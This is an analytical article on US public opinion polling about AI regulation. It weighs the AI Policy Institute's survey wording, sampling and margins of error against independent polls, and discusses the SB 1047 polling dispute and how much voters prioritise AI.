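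Later events support him. The administration temporarily revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest frontier model at the time, because of security fears. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank argues that using export controls against Anthropic was an implicit threat to other developers, which made the programme "voluntary" in name only. It also warns of executive overreach. Export controls could presumably block a public release because it would also reach foreign users.

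In one sense, this goes further than anything Colson is known to have requested, since the government has held back models. But it differs from the mandatory standards he defended in California. A company subject to SB 1047 would have known its duties in advance, and so would its competitors. Export controls applied to one model at a time give officials more freedom to respond to a sudden danger, but also to favour or punish particular companies.

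The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, is further from his position. Under it, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. Some of the proposed laws would require similar audits, but a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. In AIPI's June survey, voters preferred mandatory to voluntary review of the most capable models.

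Congress may now try to make some of these duties binding. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says that new members of Congress want stricter AI regulation, but that any bill could be vetoed by an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono sees an opportunity for modest legislation. Mandatory standards like those Colson defended in California would probably need either Trump's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

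## Is he right that the public is ahead of policymakers?

Colson is right about the general direction. Majorities in both parties want government to do more about AI than it has done, and pollsters with no connection to him have found much the same. The evidence is weaker for more specific claims, because voters' choices depend a lot on which options a pollster gives them, and few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

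His argument has four steps:

1. Voters of both parties want binding rules for advanced AI.
2. Congress has not passed them.
3. Legislators are therefore out of step with the people they represent.
4. They should act.

When the AI Policy Institute launched in August 2023, Colson said he saw "a broad consensus among Americans" that policymakers must decide which path AI takes, at a time when nearly every other issue divided the parties. In the institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*, from the same month, he added that the consensus "should encourage action from elected officials". He made the same case to POLITICO Tech that December.

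By January 2025 Colson had softened his position. He said in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* that leaders "can decide to do something different than what their constituents want", but that it was very important for them to know what their constituents wanted. This position is easier to defend because it only requires legislators to be informed. The second step of his argument is true of Congress, though several states have passed AI laws.

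### What AIPI's polls found

AIPI's best-known early poll result has been published with two different figures, and at least one of them is wrong. YouGov, a commercial pollster, surveyed 1,001 voters for the institute from 18 to 21 July 2023. The launch release now gives the result as 72% for slowing AI development and 8% for speeding it up. Early coverage, including the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*, put it at 82% to 8%. Humanist Perspectives quoted the release's sentence with the 82% figure.

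*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list by AI Impacts, records two separate questions. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On the other question, 72% wanted to slow development and deployment, and 12% wanted to go faster. AIPI seems to have corrected the first number in its release and forgotten the second. The 72% is the better measure of support for a slowdown, since someone who is happy with the current pace could still want to go "deliberately". Support for a law was lower, with 49% backing a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposing it.

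In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute. News coverage reported that 63% wanted regulation to aim at preventing superintelligence.

In later polls, respondents chose between two written policies or said they weren't sure. The same three pairs of policies appear in the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), which surveyed 1,228 people on 19–21 January 2025, and its *AI Toplines* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026.

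| Choice offered | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety rules or no regulation | 73% to 7% (20% unsure) | 78% to 8% (14% unsure) |
| Mandatory safety rules or a ban on more advanced systems | 58% to 20% (22% unsure) | 66% to 21% (13% unsure) |
| A temporary ban on more advanced systems or no regulation | 48% to 18% (34% unsure) | 63% to 17% (19% unsure) |

AIPI reworded the options between the two surveys, so the 15-point rise in the last row may not show growing support for a ban. The ban covered systems "larger" than existing ones in 2025 and "more powerful" ones in 2026. The safety-rules option changed more. In the first survey, a company could release a model only after a government oversight board had certified it. The second survey dropped the board and replaced an example about cyberattacks with one about AI "evading human control". So only the first survey's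 73%, not the second's 78%, is evidence of support for pre-deployment approval.

Much of the apparent movement also comes from people who had been unsure. Among those who picked a side, 91% preferred mandatory rules to no regulation in both surveys, and the share who preferred the ban to no regulation rose from 73% to 79%, a much smaller change than in the headline numbers.

On another question, a few added words might have made a large difference. In January 2025, 52% of respondents prioritized keeping powerful AI models away from America's enemies over giving developers freedom to innovate. In June 2026, 71% did, but by then the first option also included maintaining "America's strategic advantage".

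AIPI's largest recent samples showed support for AI regulation, as the national ones did. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) found that 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation, both among 2,830 likely voters in ten closely fought House districts and among 3,969 in eight states, most with competitive Senate races.

### How precise are the numbers?

AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points for its June 2026 survey of 1,007 people. At the usual 95% confidence level, a simple random sample of n people has a margin of at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which is about 3.1 points for 1,007 people. The same formula gives 4.2 points for about 544 people, so the survey was roughly as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

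The loss comes from weighting, which makes some answers count more than others so that the sample matches the electorate. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 55 Hispanic respondents, about 5% of the sample, and 185 Black respondents, or 18%. The institute weighted each group to 11%, so on average one Hispanic respondent's answer counted more than three times as much as one Black respondent's. Weighting is normal practice, and AIPI deserves credit for reporting the wider margin.

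An error of a few points doesn't matter for a result of 78% to 8%, but it does for closer ones. Respondents preferred local data centres with AI guardrails to no new data centres by 47% to 38%, and the margin of error on that nine-point lead is nearly eight points.

Even the 4.2 margin assumes a random sample. AIPI instead recruits from opt-in panels, whose members volunteered to take online surveys. Weighting corrects imbalances in age, race, gender, education and past vote. It can't correct for differences in how panel members and other people with the same traits feel about technology, so the margin is right only if no such differences remain. Opt-in panels may also include people who click through at random for the payment. Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* discusses this problem, and AIPI gives less weight to respondents who fail attention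 checks.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) points out that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording, and says the results closely matched its own. That is reassuring about AIPI's particular supplier, but YouGov's online panel is also made up of volunteers, so both panels could have the same bias. A random sample would be a better test.

### Do independent surveys agree?

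Two random-sample surveys from 2026 support Colson's claim that the public is ahead of policymakers. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers in March and reached 1,397 adults. Of these, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 13% thought it was doing enough. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July, found that 68% thought government had done too little and 8% too much.

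This is the best evidence for Colson's first step, because it doesn't depend on his institute's panels or question wording. But it is vaguer than he needs, since someone who says "too little" might want rules on deepfakes or children's chatbots and might never have thought about superintelligence.

The Annenberg survey also complicates AIPI's claim that partisan differences are "negligible". It found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. In AIPI's survey a month earlier, the parties were only five points apart on guardrails. The most likely explanation is that Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record while a Republican was president, whereas AIPI asked them to choose a policy. A clear majority of Republicans still said the government had done too little, so it is accurate to call the support "bipartisan", even if the gap between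 the parties isn't negligible.

Surveys about specific proposals tend to find smaller gaps. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. Respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had checked. Afterwards, 79% wanted AI programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The test was for bias, legal violations and security flaws, so this is support for prior approval but not for Colson's main concern. The survey is a useful check on question wording but a poor one on sampling, because the researchers bought part of their sample from Cint, which also supplies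 AIPI's panels.

Other pollsters have asked whether people would accept slower progress in return for safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to take their time and get AI right, even if that delayed breakthroughs.

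The mood behind these answers dates back to 2023, so if Congress is behind the public, it has been behind for about three years. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer and has barely changed since.

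### How much depends on the question?

AIPI's 78% to 8% result is partly due to the alternative it offered, a "no regulation" option that put no new duties on developers and that few politicians defend. When the June survey offered alternatives closer to what sceptics propose, they did better: 20% chose light-touch oversight, 22% voluntary review and 24% standards led by companies. Government oversight still won each time, with between 62% and 68%.

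In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". This is wrong for the 78% question, which describes two policies and gives no argument against either. When questions did include objections, such as red tape and slower innovation, support for testing or reviewing advanced models ranged from 59% to 71%. Those are still large majorities, and they are safer to quote than the 78% figure.

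The highest figures come from statements that people could only agree or disagree with. In June, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed that loss of control is a serious risk that Congress should address. Survey researchers distrust this format because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. The second statement also combines a claim about danger with a demand for action, so voters who agreed may be worried or may merely think Congress should look into it. Respondents also didn't have to say what they would give up for an off switch.

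AIPI's questions on data centres show most clearly how people's answers depend on the alternative offered. 57% wanted to keep new data centres out of their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with guardrails, though the ban was worded identically. About a fifth of respondents probably changed their answer within a minute or two, since the toplines include a note when only part of the sample answered a question, and there is no such note here.

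The institute concludes that voters mainly object to data centres without rules. That's plausible, though its guardrails option also included help for workers who lose their jobs, which may have attracted people for reasons unrelated to safety. The same caution applies to a ban on more powerful AI, which 63% chose over no regulation and 21% chose over guardrails. A campaigner could honestly quote either figure, but neither is the "true" level of support for a ban.

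### The dispute over the California polls

Critics challenged AIPI's polling most directly during the fight over SB 1047, the California bill that Colson defended in 2024. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave voters a case for and against the bill and found 59% in favour and 20% opposed. Later AIPI polls put support at 65% and then 70%. A Chamber of Commerce poll found 46% opposed, but an unaffiliated Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that its question was "really badly biased". The magazine also described AIPI as a "pro-regulation polling shop".

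Colson's answer was the survey that he wrote that September with the sceptic Dean Ball. The AI Policy Institute published three versions of the main question:

- With a short description and one main argument from each side, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.
- With fuller arguments, 54% sided with supporters and 28% with opponents.
- With the names of prominent people and groups on each side, it was 48% to 33%.

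The first result is close to AIPI's original 59%, so the charge that Colson manufactured the majority doesn't hold up. His side, which supported the bill, led in every version, but its lead fell from 37 points to 15 as voters read more about the dispute. A real campaign would expose them to much more, including advertising paid for by the industry.

Other pollsters have faced similar complaints. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accused Blue Rose Research of using "leading questions and false choices" in a survey about AI and jobs. "False choices" fairly describes AIPI's no-regulation option, but not its questions on voluntary review or the ones Ball helped write.

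### Do voters know and care enough?

In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. People can still have sensible views on a subject they know little about, and most voters couldn't explain how regulators approve drugs either. But their answers on institutional details deserve less weight. In January 2025, 38% of AIPI's respondents were unsure about a bill to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent, and Annenberg found in early 2026 that a third didn't know whether federal or state government should take the lead. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, similarly reported for Fox News that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, with little agreement on who should regulate.

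The Annenberg researchers interviewed most of their panel twice, about four months apart, so it is possible to check how settled people's opinions are. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, so people have real opinions on these questions but don't hold them very firmly.

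The low priority voters give AI is a bigger problem for Colson. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. More than a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, yet only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* (probably from 2024) asked about AI regulation by itself, and 74% called it extremely or somewhat important. Almost any serious subject would score highly on such a question, because respondents don't have to rank it against issues like the cost of living.

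AIPI admitted at its launch that AI was less salient than other topics, which is in tension with its claim in the same release that politicians had an incentive to support a slowdown. A policy that 80% of people support but almost nobody votes on gives a legislator little reason to upset a wealthy industry. Members of Congress may therefore understand public opinion well and have concluded that ignoring it would lose them few votes. In that case more polls showing large majorities won't change much, and Colson would do better to show that voters will punish inaction.

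There are some signs that AI policy might affect how people vote. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), which opposes preemption but tried to word its questions neutrally, found that people were willing to vote against candidates over AI policy. In AIPI's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. What people say about a future election is a poor guide to how they will vote, so the better test will be whether AI ranks higher when pollsters ask voters for their top issues.

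### Does a majority make a policy wise?

AIPI said at its launch that measuring opinion would show active AI policy to be right "on the merits", as well as more representative. Polls can help show whether a policy represents public opinion, but not whether it is right on the merits. Most voters could favour a licensing system that turned out to miss dangerous models, or one that kept small companies out of the market.

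Some of the disagreement is about values, though, and on those questions the public's view should count for a lot. Colson said in 2023 that society needs "to choose what risks we are willing to endure" for the sake of progress. An engineer may be better than a voter at estimating the chance of a disaster, but has no special authority to decide how large a chance other people should have to live with. When pollsters asked the public about that trade-off, large majorities chose caution.

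Designing the rules is a different matter, and the Maryland survey is the most useful on it because its respondents had also heard the case against regulation. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Most of them favoured regulation anyway. They had accepted that the rules would have drawbacks, which an agree-or-disagree question can't establish, but they had no way of knowing whether a government test would work.

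People can support regulation without trusting the regulator. In a June 2023 Ipsos poll listed by AI Impacts, 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, and 83% did not trust companies to develop it responsibly. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that experts and the public share these doubts about who should govern AI. Given all this, a legislator could reasonably start with testing and disclosure, which most voters support and which would produce evidence on whether stricter rules could work.
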